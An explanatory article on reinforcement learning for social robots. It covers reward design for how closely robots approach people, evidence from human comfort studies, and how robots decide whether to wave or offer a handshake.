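# Safety of robots that learn by reinforcement how to approach and respond to people

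## What the robot decides and how reward teaches it

Social robots work among people and communicate with them. Examples include guides in shopping malls, delivery carts in hospitals, and humanoids at trade fairs. For a long time, engineers programmed their social behavior as fixed rules. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behavior to get higher rewards in future. Robots have learned to walk and grasp this way. They can also learn social decisions, such as how near to come to a person, whether to return a wave, and when to leave someone alone. If the rewards for these decisions are badly chosen, the robot may learn behavior that frightens or injures someone.

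When someone three metres from a robot in a lobby raises a hand, the robot can approach, wave back, hold out its own hand, or wait. The raised hand may be a greeting, a request to stop, or the start of a stretch. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) describes five days in which a hidden operator steered a trash barrel on wheels around a university café. The barrel approached people 106 times, and in 64 of those approaches the people showed no interest and the robot withdrew. The count gives some idea of how often a robot should withdraw, although the operator deliberately bothered people who looked busy, so a more tactful robot would see fewer refusals.

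### States, rewards and return

Reinforcement learning divides the encounter into steps. At step *t* the robot is in a state *S<sub>t</sub>*, a description of the situation that includes the person's position, the direction they face and their raised hand. It takes an action *A<sub>t</sub>*, here one of the four above, then enters a new state and receives a reward *R<sub>t+1</sub>*, a single number. The policy, written π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*, and training changes the policy. A real robot never has the full state, since nothing on camera shows whether the person wants company. In *Think When It Matters*, Ahmadi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) therefore give their navigation policy only observations: a depth image, the direction of the goal and the distance to the nearest person.

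Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, write it as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0 only the next reward counts. With γ near 1 the robot can afford to wait for something better.

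The reward values a designer chooses affect how sure a robot must be that a person is willing before it offers its hand. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, a completed handshake earns 1, and an ignored hand earns −0.1. The two rewards come from a handshaking robot that Akalin and Loutfi describe. Suppose also that the person will certainly shake hands at the third step, and may already be willing at the first, with probability *p*. A robot that waits until the third step collects 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. A robot that offers its hand at once collects 1 if the person is willing and −0.1 + 0.81 = 0.71 if not, so offering at once has the higher expected return when *p* exceeds about 0.34. If the designer raises the penalty for an ignored hand from 0.1 to 1, the threshold for the same person rises to 0.84.

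The robot does not know these returns in advance and has to estimate them. Q-learning, the method that Akalin and Loutfi found most often in social robots, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the return that follows action *a* in state *s*. After every step it moves the estimate a little towards what happened:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s, a) = (1 - \alpha)\, Q_{\text{old}}(s, a) + \alpha \left( r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s', b) \right)$$

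Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the robot's new state, and *b* is any action available there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the update. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's parameters directly, in whichever direction raises the expected return. One of them, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far the policy can shift in a single update, and engineers commonly use it to train large networks in simulation. The bandit is a simpler method that ignores any effect of an action on the next state and tracks only how well each of a few options has been rewarded.

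All of these methods need exploration, because a robot that has never waited has no estimate of the value of waiting. In the most common approach, the robot usually takes the action it currently estimates to be best, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. In the lobby, with ε at 0.1, the robot chooses randomly among approaching, waving, reaching out and waiting on about one step in ten, regardless of the person's expression. This is harmless in simulation but could upset a real person.

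### Distances between people

How near to come is the social decision that researchers have studied longest, and most of them start from Edward T. Hall, the American anthropologist who coined the word proxemics in 1963 for the study of how people use space. Hall divided the space around a person into four zones:

- intimate, from 0 to 0.45 m
- personal, from 0.45 to 1.2 m
- social, from 1.2 to 3.6 m
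- public, beyond 3.6 m

Hall worked in feet, so metric versions differ by a few centimetres from one paper to the next.

These figures describe people with other people and may not apply to a waist-high barrel or a humanoid. The robot's job also seems to matter. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025) note in *Integrating Perceptions* that people may want more room around a delivery robot than around one that cares for them. The café study offers some support for Hall's numbers, because shifts of gaze to the barrel peaked at a distance of about 1.2 m, the border between the personal and social zones. But this is the distance at which people noticed the robot, which may not be where they would like it to stop.

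### Being safe and feeling safe

Physical safety is freedom from injury by collision, force or a falling robot. Perceived safety is a person's sense of being safe near the robot, and either kind can exist without the other. *Safe Spot* (2024), a study of four-legged robots, links perceived safety to familiarity, predictability and a sense of control as well as to danger.

Pandey and colleagues ran a mock medical evacuation with 61 participants, mostly students, with a mean age of 20. The robot carried 31 of them as casualties along an 11 m route while the other 30 watched. Each participant went through two trials in each of three modes, at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75 m/s. Among the casualties, perceived safety fell with repetition, although the researchers had expected familiarity to make people feel safer. The route and speeds did not change, so measurements of distance and velocity would not have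 explained the decline.

To connect the two kinds of safety, the same study uses an index that runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe):

$$\mathrm{GSI} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\left[\frac{d - \left(s(v)\,\frac{v^2}{2A_{\max}} + D_{\min}\right)}{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}\right]^{\rho},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Here *d* is the distance between robot and person, *v* the speed at which they close, *s*(*v*) the sign of that speed, and *A*<sub>max</sub> the robot's maximum deceleration, so the middle term is a stopping distance. *D*<sub>min</sub> and *D*<sub>max</sub> are 0.46 and 3.7 m, taken from Hall's zones. The bracket contains only physical quantities, and the exponent ρ adjusts the index for how wary the person is. For a robot that closes at 0.5 m/s from 1.5 m away and can brake at 1 m/s², the index is 0.28 with ρ at 1, 0.53 for a relaxed person with ρ at 0.5, and 0.08 for a wary one with ρ at 2. Pandey and colleagues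 fitted ρ to the participants' own ratings after the trials and found that it differed between casualties and bystanders, and that people fell into a small number of types. They did not use the fitted values to control the robot, so it is still unknown whether doing so would make people feel safer.

A person can also feel at ease while in danger. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that a kindergarten boy at an amusement park in Xinjiang in 2026 leaned in close to a humanoid performing martial arts, and a spinning kick hit him in the abdomen. The force was about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg object, and the boy reportedly escaped serious injury. He presumably did not feel threatened by the robot, since he leaned towards it. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) relays the engineers' account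 that the robot was working as intended. Robots at such shows typically run through programmed moves, so the kick is not evidence about learned behaviour, but it does bear on the choice of reward. If a robot earned reward whenever people came closer, the boy's approach would have counted as a success until the kick. By contrast, a reward based only on distance and speed would have missed the unease of the evacuation casualties.

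### Which part of the robot learns

After a robot chooses to shake hands, it still has to coordinate about thirty joints and keep its balance. Designers usually split the work between an upper layer that picks the social action and a lower layer that moves the body. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) surveys designs in which the upper layer is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can interpret a scene in words. Such a model takes from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds to answer. The lower layer has to update the motion about ten times a second or faster, so it keeps using the latest answer until a new one arrives. In two seconds, a person walking at 1.3 m/s covers 2.6 m, enough to reach the robot from the middle of Hall's social zone. In Cai and colleagues' formulation, the lower layer therefore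 also enforces a minimum distance from every nearby person's predicted position.

In the humanoids of 2025 and 2026, reinforcement learning mostly trains the lower layer. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a controller on more than 100 million frames of human motion capture. The reward rises as the robot's pose and velocity match the recording, and falls when the motion is jerky or unstable. On a real robot, the controller completed 123 of 124 test motions. The reward as described has no term for bystanders, and the training recordings include about 50,000 clips of combat and 38,000 of gestures. Such a controller is built to reproduce a kick as faithfully as a wave, and the layer above determines which one it performs beside a child.

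That upper layer often learns by copying people, without any reward. *Social Humanoid* (Maluleke, Ni and colleagues, 2026) puts a generative model of paired human motion on top of SONIC. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (Shibata, Amaya and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to refine handshakes and hugs taken from recordings, then trains the final policy by imitation. For the café robot, Bu and colleagues tested a vision-language model on two-second clips of the recorded encounters. For each clip, the model chose whether to approach, leave, or keep probing for a clearer sign.

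*Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) compares more than 100 works that use deep reinforcement learning, which relies on large neural networks, to move robots among people. On these wheeled robots, by contrast, the learned policy picks the path and therefore how closely the robot passes people. The policy's role is changing here too. Ahmadi and colleagues use a policy trained on reward for routine driving and switch to a vision-language model when people are close, which raised the success rate by 20% on one simulated benchmark and 3% on another. The switch depends on how many recent steps the robot spent within 1 m of anyone, so the vision-language model, which has better social judgement, takes over only after the robot has already come that close.

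In other systems, reward shapes the robot's choice directly. *SocialNav-MoE* (2025), for example, uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune the vision-language model itself. "Trained by reinforcement learning" is therefore a loose description of a robot, since it may refer only to how the robot keeps its balance and not to how it behaves around people.

### Where the reward comes from

Where reward does teach the social decision, it is most often a formula written by the designer. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), the robot earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an obstacle. It also receives a small penalty within 0.2 m of a person, which grows as it gets closer. Even twice that distance is within the range Hall called intimate. Anyone can read a written reward, and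 a simulator can calculate it millions of times with almost no computing power, but it contains only what the designer thought of. *SocialNav* (2025), a much broader navigation model, still relies on hand-crafted reward rules, and the paper lists richer reward signals as a next step.

A robot can also take its reward from a person's physical reactions. Mitsunaga and colleagues, whose experiments Akalin and Loutfi summarise, had the robot Robovie II track how much people shifted position and how long they looked at it. The robot used these signals of comfort to adjust its distance, eye contact, timing and speed. Other robots have used smiles, laughter or estimates of engagement. This method requires no extra work from the person, but the reward is only a proxy. The software has to recognise the signal correctly, and the signal has to mean what the designer assumes. For example, people look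 for a long time both at machines they enjoy and at machines that worry them.

The remaining source is a rating that the person gives deliberately, for example by pressing a button, or by stroking a robot dog for "good" and tapping it for "bad". Such ratings come closest to asking people what they want, but they are scarce. Someone who presses a button every ten seconds gives 360 ratings an hour, far too few to train a large network from scratch. Akalin and Loutfi also report that people rate less often as training goes on and praise more readily than they punish. When someone stops giving ratings late in a session, they may approve of what the robot is doing or may be bored.

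People can also judge the same robot action differently in the same situation. A robot trained on their average score would greet everyone from the same distance, including those who had rated that distance badly. To account for these differences, Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, adapt a film recommendation method, treating people as viewers and scenes as films, to predict how appropriate each person would find each action. On two datasets of human judgements, this brought the predictions closer to what individuals had said.

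## Setting the approach distance through the reward

A designer who writes a distance penalty by hand has to decide where it starts and how steeply it grows. Hall's zones are the usual source for those numbers, but since the 2000s researchers have also measured the distances people accept from robots. They either let a person stop an approaching robot, or drive the robot past someone and ask how comfortable that was.

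### How close people let robots come

Early experiments gave very different results for how close people let a robot come. *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Walters and colleagues in which about 40% of participants were comfortable with a robot nearer than 0.45 m, inside Hall's intimate zone. It also cites Torta and colleagues, whose older participants stopped a small humanoid at 1.6 to 1.8 m. Walters's group suggested that the people who let the robot come so close did not see it as a social being. *Making Appearances* (Joosse, Lohse and colleagues, 2021) reports a finding that fits this idea. Participants reacted more strongly when a person came too close than when a robot did.

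*CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026) measured how close people were comfortable letting a current humanoid robot approach them head-on. The robot, 1.18 m tall and about 30 kg, walked at 0.4 m/s towards 41 seated people, starting 3.5 m away. Each person clicked a mouse when the robot was as close as they found comfortable. The robot held its arms in one of four positions, from hanging down to reaching 45 cm forward. From the stopping distances, the researchers estimated how near the robot could come before 20% of people would have stopped it. The estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.47 m, depending on the arm position.

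People stopped the robot 31 to 36 cm farther away when its arms were fully extended than when they hung down. The arms reached 45 cm, so the extended hands were still about 10 cm closer to the person than the chest was with the arms down. A penalty based on distance from the robot's torso would therefore miss most of the effect, while one based on distance from its nearest surface would slightly overstate it.

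The same participants also met the robot in a room half as wide. The narrower room changed their comfort ratings and pupil responses but did not detectably change where they stopped the robot, so people can be less at ease without stopping a robot sooner. The participants also held a stop button. People without one, such as visitors in a lobby, may want more room than these figures suggest.

### Speed, direction and size

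Comfort does not switch on at a particular distance. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (2022), a follow-up from the same group in Eindhoven, 32 people walked down a corridor while Pepper, a wheeled humanoid about 1.2 m tall, drove past them at 0.35 m/s. On a seven-point scale, average comfort rose from 4.12 when the two passed with their centres 50 cm apart to 6.65 at 110 cm. Beyond 90 cm, each further 10 cm made no significant difference. Both Eindhoven papers describe the rise with an inverted Gaussian, which Neggers and colleagues write as

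$$\text{comfort} = 1 + a_0\left(1 - e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *d* is the passing distance, *a*<sub>0</sub> the height of the curve and σ its width. For people standing still, σ came out between 0.42 and 0.50 m when the robot passed in front or to the side. The curve has no natural cut-off. A designer who picks a comfort of 6 out of 7 gets a passing distance of about 80 cm, or a gap of 36 cm between the two bodies, but the choice of 6 is arbitrary.

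A robot can also keep too much distance. When Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt had a robot pass ten people in a corridor in 2006, the participants disliked it entering their intimate zone but found a very wide detour unnecessary. The order of encounters affected ratings too. In the Eindhoven corridor, people rated the same set of distances lower on average when the robot came nearer on each successive pass (5.64) than when it moved farther away (6.19).

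People are less comfortable when a robot approaches faster. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) sent a wheeled robot towards 32 volunteers in a hallway 3.2 m wide, at 1.4 m/s for half of them and 2.8 m/s for the rest. Mean comfort was 4.04 out of 5 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one. Comfort correlated most strongly with projected time to collision (how soon the two would collide if both kept going), followed by minimum distance and speed. It rose steeply with distance at around 0.5 m, then levelled off. All these relationships were moderate, so a robot that measured distance, speed and time to collision perfectly would still misjudge many people.

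The direction from which a robot passes has a large effect on comfort. Neggers and colleagues had Pepper pass people who stood still, and comfort averaged 5.47 when it passed in front and 4.19 when it passed behind. For a boxy industrial robot the difference was smaller, 5.36 against 4.87. Some participants could hear the robot behind them and feel the floor vibrate without knowing where it was going. In the 2022 experiments, people who were walking showed a similar preference, rating being overtaken at 4.55 and being passed from the front at 5.51.

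The evidence on size is weaker. *SensHRPS* (2025), citing earlier literature, reports that people often give taller or more human-like robots more space. Joosse and colleagues reviewed the findings on height and call them inconclusive. In one experiment they describe, people felt less comfortable with a 170 cm robot than with a 35 cm one, but the taller robot also had a humanoid body, so either feature could explain the result. In another, people had no overall preference between robots 120 cm and 140 cm tall.

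The right distance also depends on the robot's purpose. A robot that passed people at 80 cm in the Eindhoven corridor scored about 6 out of 7, but the humanoid in *CALM*, with its arms down, would already have been too close for a fifth of its seated participants at 88 cm. Although the experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, a robot that walks straight at someone probably needs more room than one passing by, and a single radius in the reward cannot suit both.

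### Three ways to write distance into a reward

The simplest option is a threshold penalty, which reduces the robot's reward only when it is within a set distance of someone. The multi-task navigation system described earlier uses one, with a small penalty inside 0.2 m. It is easy to check whether a robot has crossed the threshold. But if the threshold is Hall's 0.45 m, a robot that passes at 0.5 m gets no penalty, although comfort in the corridor kept rising with distance until about 0.9 m. The penalty also stays at zero as the robot nears the threshold, so early in training the robot has to cross it many times before it learns where it is.

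A closing-speed penalty lowers the robot's reward when it reduces the gap to a person quickly. Jafari and colleagues' results support the idea, since time to collision depends on closing speed as well as distance. But a robot parked 0.3 m from someone's face has a closing speed of zero, so it receives no penalty. The penalty can also be too small when the robot overtakes someone. A robot moving at 1.25 m/s closes at only 0.25 m/s when it comes up behind a person walking at 1 m/s, compared with 2.25 m/s when they meet head-on. A penalty proportional to closing speed would therefore be one-ninth as large for overtaking, even though people found overtaking less comfortable.

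The third option is a smooth field, which assigns a penalty to every point around a person, high near the body and decreasing with distance. The robot then gets some feedback on every step. The field resembles the gradual curve that the Eindhoven group measured, but the designer has to choose many more numbers.

Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, compared three rewards in simulation: a threshold-based reward from Nishimura and Yonetani, a closing-speed reward from Maddumage and colleagues, and a smooth field they built themselves.

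### A field built from Hall's zones

The cost at distance *d* from one person is a sum of four bell curves, one for each of Hall's zones:

$$\phi(d) = \sum_{k} A_k \exp\left(-\frac{(d-\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right)$$

Here μ is the distance at which each curve peaks, σ its width and *A* its height. Soualhi and colleagues chose these values:

| Zone | μ (m) | σ (m) | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
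| Personal | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Social | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Public | 2.60 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The curves overlap, so the total falls smoothly from 0.62 at the person's centre to 0.42 at 0.45 m, 0.17 at 1.2 m and 0.06 at 2 m. The measured comfort curve falls faster. With its width σ at 0.45 m, the loss of comfort is 61% of its maximum at 0.45 m and only 3% at 1.2 m, whereas the field still has 27% of its peak at 1.2 m. The field is therefore cautious beyond a metre for a robot that only drives past. It fits the head-on approaches in *CALM* better, since many people there stopped the robot at about that distance.

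When several people are nearby, their fields add up, and the formula 1 − *e*<sup>−sum</sup> keeps the resulting penalty below 1. The penalty is 0.26 at a spot 0.8 m from one person and 0.45 at a spot 0.8 m from each of two people. This discourages the robot from cutting between people who are talking, even though the system does not recognise groups.

The reward does not use the cost at the robot's own position. It uses an intrusion cost *C*, which averages the map over a disc of radius 5 m around the robot, with nearer points weighted more heavily. The weighting is gentle: a point at the edge of the disc still counts about a third as much as one at the centre. At each step *t* the robot receives

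$$r_{\text{prox},t} = -\lambda\,(C_t - C_{t-1})$$

with λ set to 15. It loses reward when *C* rises and gains reward when *C* falls. It also earns 1 for every metre of progress towards its goal, 10 for arriving and −10 for a collision.

Because the average is wide, *C* changes little as the robot approaches a person, a consequence the paper does not discuss. A rough calculation from the published parameters, for a single person in an otherwise empty space, gives a *C* of about 0.060 when the robot is 0.45 m away and 0.057 when it is 1.2 m away. Moving in from 1.2 to 0.45 m therefore lowers the reward by about 0.05, while the same 0.75 m adds 0.75 if it lies on the way to the goal. *C* depends mostly on how many people are within 5 m, which may be why the trained robots in the paper's sample runs took wide arcs around the edge of the crowd.

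People the robot does not detect add nothing to *C*. The simulated robot could see in all directions, so this rarely mattered. A robot with a forward-facing camera could lower *C* and earn reward by turning away from someone, without changing its distance from them.

### Why an intrusion is repaid

The reward depends on the change in *C*, so over a whole run the terms cancel. This part is an analysis of the published formula and not a result that Soualhi and colleagues report. Without discounting,

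$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\lambda\,(C_t - C_{t-1}) = -\lambda\,(C_T - C_0)$$

When the reward at each step is the change in a potential, the total depends only on where the robot starts and ends. A robot that drives into a cluster of people loses reward on the way in and regains the same amount on the way out, however long it stayed. A threshold penalty instead subtracts reward for every step the robot spends within the set distance, and the robot doesn't regain it by leaving.

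Discounting changes this a little, because the reward for leaving a crowd comes later than the penalty for entering it and so counts for less. Suppose *C* rises from 0.1 to 0.3 as the robot enters a crowd, and falls back ten steps later. The penalty for entering is 15 × 0.2 = 3. With the paper's discount factor γ of 0.99, the reward for leaving counts as 3 × 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or 2.71. The net penalty is 0.29, equal in size to the reward for moving 29 cm towards the goal.

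The same reward can be split into two parts:

$$-\lambda\,(C_t - C_{t-1}) = -\lambda\,(\gamma C_t - C_{t-1}) \; - \; \lambda(1-\gamma)\,C_t$$

The first part is potential-based shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can add γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to any reward, where Φ is any function of the state, without changing which policy is best. The discounted terms cancel along every path, except for a constant fixed by the starting state, so they cannot favour one route over another. Here Φ is −λ*C*. The second part is an ordinary penalty on every step, equal to 0.15 × *C* when λ is 15 and γ is 0.99.

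By the theorem, the first part can help the robot learn faster but cannot make a route that keeps clear of people better than one that intrudes on them. Any lasting preference for keeping clear has to come from the small leftover penalty or from the end of the run. The final step carries only the reward for reaching the goal or colliding, so if the robot's goal lies among people, the penalty already given for intruding on them there is never cancelled.

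In practice, training does not find the best possible policy, and shaping can affect which policy it finds. The improvements that Soualhi and colleagues measured could therefore come from the leftover penalty, from easier learning, or from both. They did not compare their reward with one that replaces *C*<sub>t</sub> with γ*C*<sub>t</sub> and adds back the remainder at the end, which would remove the penalty and show how much the shaping contributes by itself.

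The size of the leftover penalty also depends on γ, which designers usually set for other reasons. If someone raised γ to 0.999 to make the robot plan further ahead, the penalty would shrink from 0.15 × *C* to 0.015 × *C* without any visible change in the reward formula. Soualhi and colleagues prefer the change in *C* because it can give a less noisy learning signal. A designer who wants to penalize time spent close to people could keep that signal and add a separate penalty on *C* itself, at a rate chosen for that purpose.

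### What the simulated robots learned

Soualhi and colleagues trained two existing neural network designs, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, with each reward. They trained each combination three times using PPO, for ten million steps each time. The robot shared the space with 15 simulated people, who crossed from one side of a ring to the other in the circle scenario and moved along a passage in the corridor scenario. The table gives the share of test runs that ended in a collision, followed by the average closest distance to a person.

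| Scenario and network | No social reward | Threshold | Closing speed | Smooth field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, AttnGraph | 13%, 0.48 m | 16%, 0.53 m | 13%, 0.55 m | 12%, 0.65 m |
| Circle, MultiSoc | 11%, 0.48 m | 16%, 0.46 m | 13%, 0.55 m | 10%, 0.58 m |
| Corridor, AttnGraph | 27%, 0.16 m | 31%, 0.34 m | 37%, 0.35 m | 23%, 0.67 m |
| Corridor, MultiSoc | 38%, 0.19 m | 33%, 0.35 m | 19%, 0.61 m | 20%, 0.71 m |

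The smooth field kept the robot farthest from people in all four cases. It also cut the share of time the robot spent within 0.45 m of someone, for example from 11.1% to 6.6% with AttnGraph in the circle. However, it made trips slower by about half a second to two seconds, on journeys of 11 to 13 seconds.

The collision results are less favorable. The threshold reward led to more collisions than no social reward in three of the four cases. The closing-speed reward tied with the smooth field for the fewest collisions in the corridor with MultiSoc, but with AttnGraph it raised collisions from 27% to 37%. Even with the smooth field, about one in five corridor runs ended with the robot hitting a person. A robot using such a policy would need a separate mechanism to stop it before being put in a real corridor.

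The distances also look better than they should, because Soualhi and colleagues computed them only from runs in which the robot reached its goal. They excluded failed runs because these are often short and would distort the averages, and they report collisions separately. But in every excluded collision, the distance to a person fell to zero. Counting those runs as zero would reduce the corridor figure for AttnGraph with the smooth field from 0.67 m to about 0.51 m. The same correction would reduce the figure for the robot with no social reward from 0.16 m to about 0.12 m, so the robot with the smooth field would still keep a greater distance from people.

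Raising λ made the robot keep a larger distance from people and spend less time close to them. When λ was too high, the robot avoided gaps it could have used and reached its goal less often. This fits the analysis above, because the leftover penalty grows in proportion to λ. However, a stronger learning signal could have the same effect.

Soualhi and colleagues also tried a field aligned with each person's direction of motion, as older path planners often do. It performed worse on almost every social measure. With AttnGraph, the robot spent 4.1% of the time within 0.25 m of a person, compared with 1.4% for the round field. They suggest that a stretched field makes the penalty change abruptly whenever someone turns, which makes learning harder. The robot did not learn to prefer passing in front of people over passing behind them with either field, and intrusions were split almost evenly between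 the two. In Eindhoven, people's comfort ratings for the two differed by more than a point when the robot was a humanoid. The robot's observations include people's positions but not which way they face, so it would have had to infer that from their movement.

All of this happened in simulation, with simulated people who follow a fixed rule for avoiding collisions. Nobody rated the robot's behaviour, and the paper leaves a study of human preferences and tests on a real robot to future work.

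### Approaching in order to interact

A robot has to come close to greet someone or join a conversation, but every reward described so far penalizes it for doing so. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Socially Appropriate Robot Approaching Behavior Toward Groups using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by using an existing model of how people arrange themselves in conversation. In the model, one force pushes group members apart when they stand too close, another keeps the space in the middle equally shared, and a third pulls in anyone left outside.

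The robot's reward had five parts:

- reward for moving the way the forces push it, which leads it to a free place in the group
- a term meant to keep it from moving against the forces
- a penalty for the time it takes
- a bonus for joining successfully
- a penalty for making the other members move

An "egoism" weight multiplied the first four parts and an "altruism" weight multiplied the last. Gao, Yang and colleagues trained the robot with PPO to join two simulated people, then compared it with a robot that only followed the forces. Twenty students who watched videos showing the scene from above found the trained robot more polite, more sociable and less rude. Twelve people who stood in a group with a real Pepper agreed. Neither set of raters found the trained robot significantly more human-like.

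The altruism penalty is questionable, though, because people in a conversation normally shift to let a newcomer in, as they do in the model. Penalizing every such movement punishes the robot for being welcomed as well as for barging in. The ratings do not show whether this matters, because they compare whole behaviours rather than the separate parts of the reward.

Raggioli, D'Asaro and Rossi (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Approaching Behavior*, considered a robot that has to come near for a different reason. It monitors older people at home, and needs to be close enough to recognise what they are doing without distracting them. The acceptable stopping distance depends on the activity: 0.3 to 1.5 m for someone at a computer, 0.6 to 1.8 m for someone watching television, and 1.8 to 3.0 m for someone ironing. One policy brings the robot into this range. Another then chooses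 a last step forward of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 m, with the reward

$$r = -(1 - A \times D)$$

where *A* is the robot's confidence about the activity, which rises as it gets closer, and *D* is the person's disengagement, meaning how little they notice the robot. Both lie between 0 and 1.

In 9,000 simulated test runs, the learned last step brought the robot to an average distance of 1.54 m, with disengagement at 0.45 and a success rate of 77%. A robot that never took the last step stayed at 1.79 m, but people noticed it less (disengagement was 0.52) and it succeeded in 84% of runs. Staying put looks better under the reward that Raggioli and colleagues wrote, though they call the learned behaviour a favourable compromise. Confidence falls by only a tenth of its value per metre, so moving 25 cm closer gains very little. Multiplying the averages gives an *A* × *D* of roughly 0.43 for standing still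 and 0.38 for the learned step, before allowing for errors in recognising the activity.

The simulated person is also crude. Raggioli and colleagues drew disengagement at random between the lowest and highest values recorded from 20 real people with a robot at 1.5 and 2.5 m. For watching television, the range was 0.31 to 0.91 at 1.5 m and 0.05 to 0.90 at 2.5 m, so the simulated viewer tends to ignore the robot more when it is closer. This pattern may be due to the small sample, but the policy still learns from it.

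Other researchers have tried to have the robot discover the boundary itself. In *Proxemic behavior in navigation tasks using reinforcement learning* (Millán-Arias, Fernandes and Cruz, 2022), a simulated robot learned about a person's space only from a discomfort signal it received when it intruded. It learned a path that stopped at the edge of that space. The person, their space and the robot's starting point never changed, so the robot didn't learn how to find another person's boundary.

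More recent work separates avoiding people from joining them. *Learning Human–Robot Proxemics Models from Experimental Data* (2025) uses recordings of people who walk around a group of three and then join it. Their paths around the group give a map of where the robot should not go, which it uses to choose its route. The places where they stopped give a second map, which it uses to choose its destination. Both maps come directly from the recordings, without reinforcement learning, but either could supply values for a reward. Evidence that people like the result is still limited, as it comes from ten people who rated videos of a simulated robot.

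In a planning example in *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang set a goal 1.10 m from the person and allowed at most a 20% chance that the person would stop the robot. Under that limit, the robot could not reach the goal with its arms fully extended, but it could if it halted farther out, lowered its arms and then continued. A reward for approaching should therefore depend on posture as well as distance, and should favour arriving with the arms lowered. Handshakes complicate this because the robot must raise an arm once it is close, which the experiment did not include.

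## Deciding how to respond to a gesture

A robot close enough to shake hands still has to judge whether the person wants to. *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attempt to learn this from reward alone. A Pepper robot spent 14 days in places such as a cafeteria, a department reception and several common rooms, where it learned to greet the people it met.

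### Fourteen days of handshakes

At each step, Pepper chose one of four actions:

- wait, while turning its head at random
- look towards a person and follow them with its head
- wave and say hello
- raise its right hand for a few seconds, and close it if something touches it

A touch sensor on the robot's hand, hidden under a woollen glove, determined the reward. As in the lobby example, the robot received 1 for a completed handshake and −0.1 when the person ignored its hand. The other three actions earned 0. Looking and waving could therefore become valuable only by making a later handshake more likely.

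The robot's state was the last eight frames from an ordinary camera and a depth camera, which cover less than a second at ten frames per second. Each camera had its own neural network, trained by Q-learning. The robot averaged the two networks' estimates of each action's value and took the action with the highest average. It spent about four hours a day among people and trained afterwards, because pausing to train would have interrupted its encounters.

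The trained robot waited when people walked away, carried things or worked on a laptop. It waved at someone coming down the stairs towards it, and offered its hand to someone standing directly in front of it. When a person stood in front of it to take its picture, it looked at them and kept its hand down.

To test the policy, Qureshi's group showed three volunteers 560 recorded situations with the robot's choice in each, and asked whether it was right. The robot's choice matched the volunteers' in 90.7% of situations, which the paper lists as the true positive rate. The paper also gives an accuracy of 95.3%, but this overstates how often the volunteers agreed with the robot. The published error rates suggest that this figure scores every situation four times, once for each action. If the volunteers preferred a wave and the robot waited, the robot would be marked wrong on waving and waiting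 but right on looking and shaking hands. Random choice would score 62.5% on this measure. Seeing the robot's choice before judging it probably also made the volunteers more likely to agree.

### What a penalty for refusal means

Qureshi and colleagues then trained five networks with penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 for a failed handshake. With no penalty the robot always tried to shake hands, and with a penalty of 1 it was reluctant to. They describe this as a change from amiable to rude, although someone who dislikes being approached might call the first robot rude and the second amiable. The volunteers agreed most with the network trained with a penalty of 0.1.

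A short calculation shows how sure each penalty requires the robot to be. Let *p* be the chance that the person accepts and *c* the penalty if they do not. Ignoring later rewards, offering a hand has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, and every other action has a reward of 0. Offering is therefore better when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Penalty *c* | Lowest chance of acceptance at which offering pays | Refusals that cancel one handshake |
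|---|---|---|
| 0 | any chance above 0 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 9% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |

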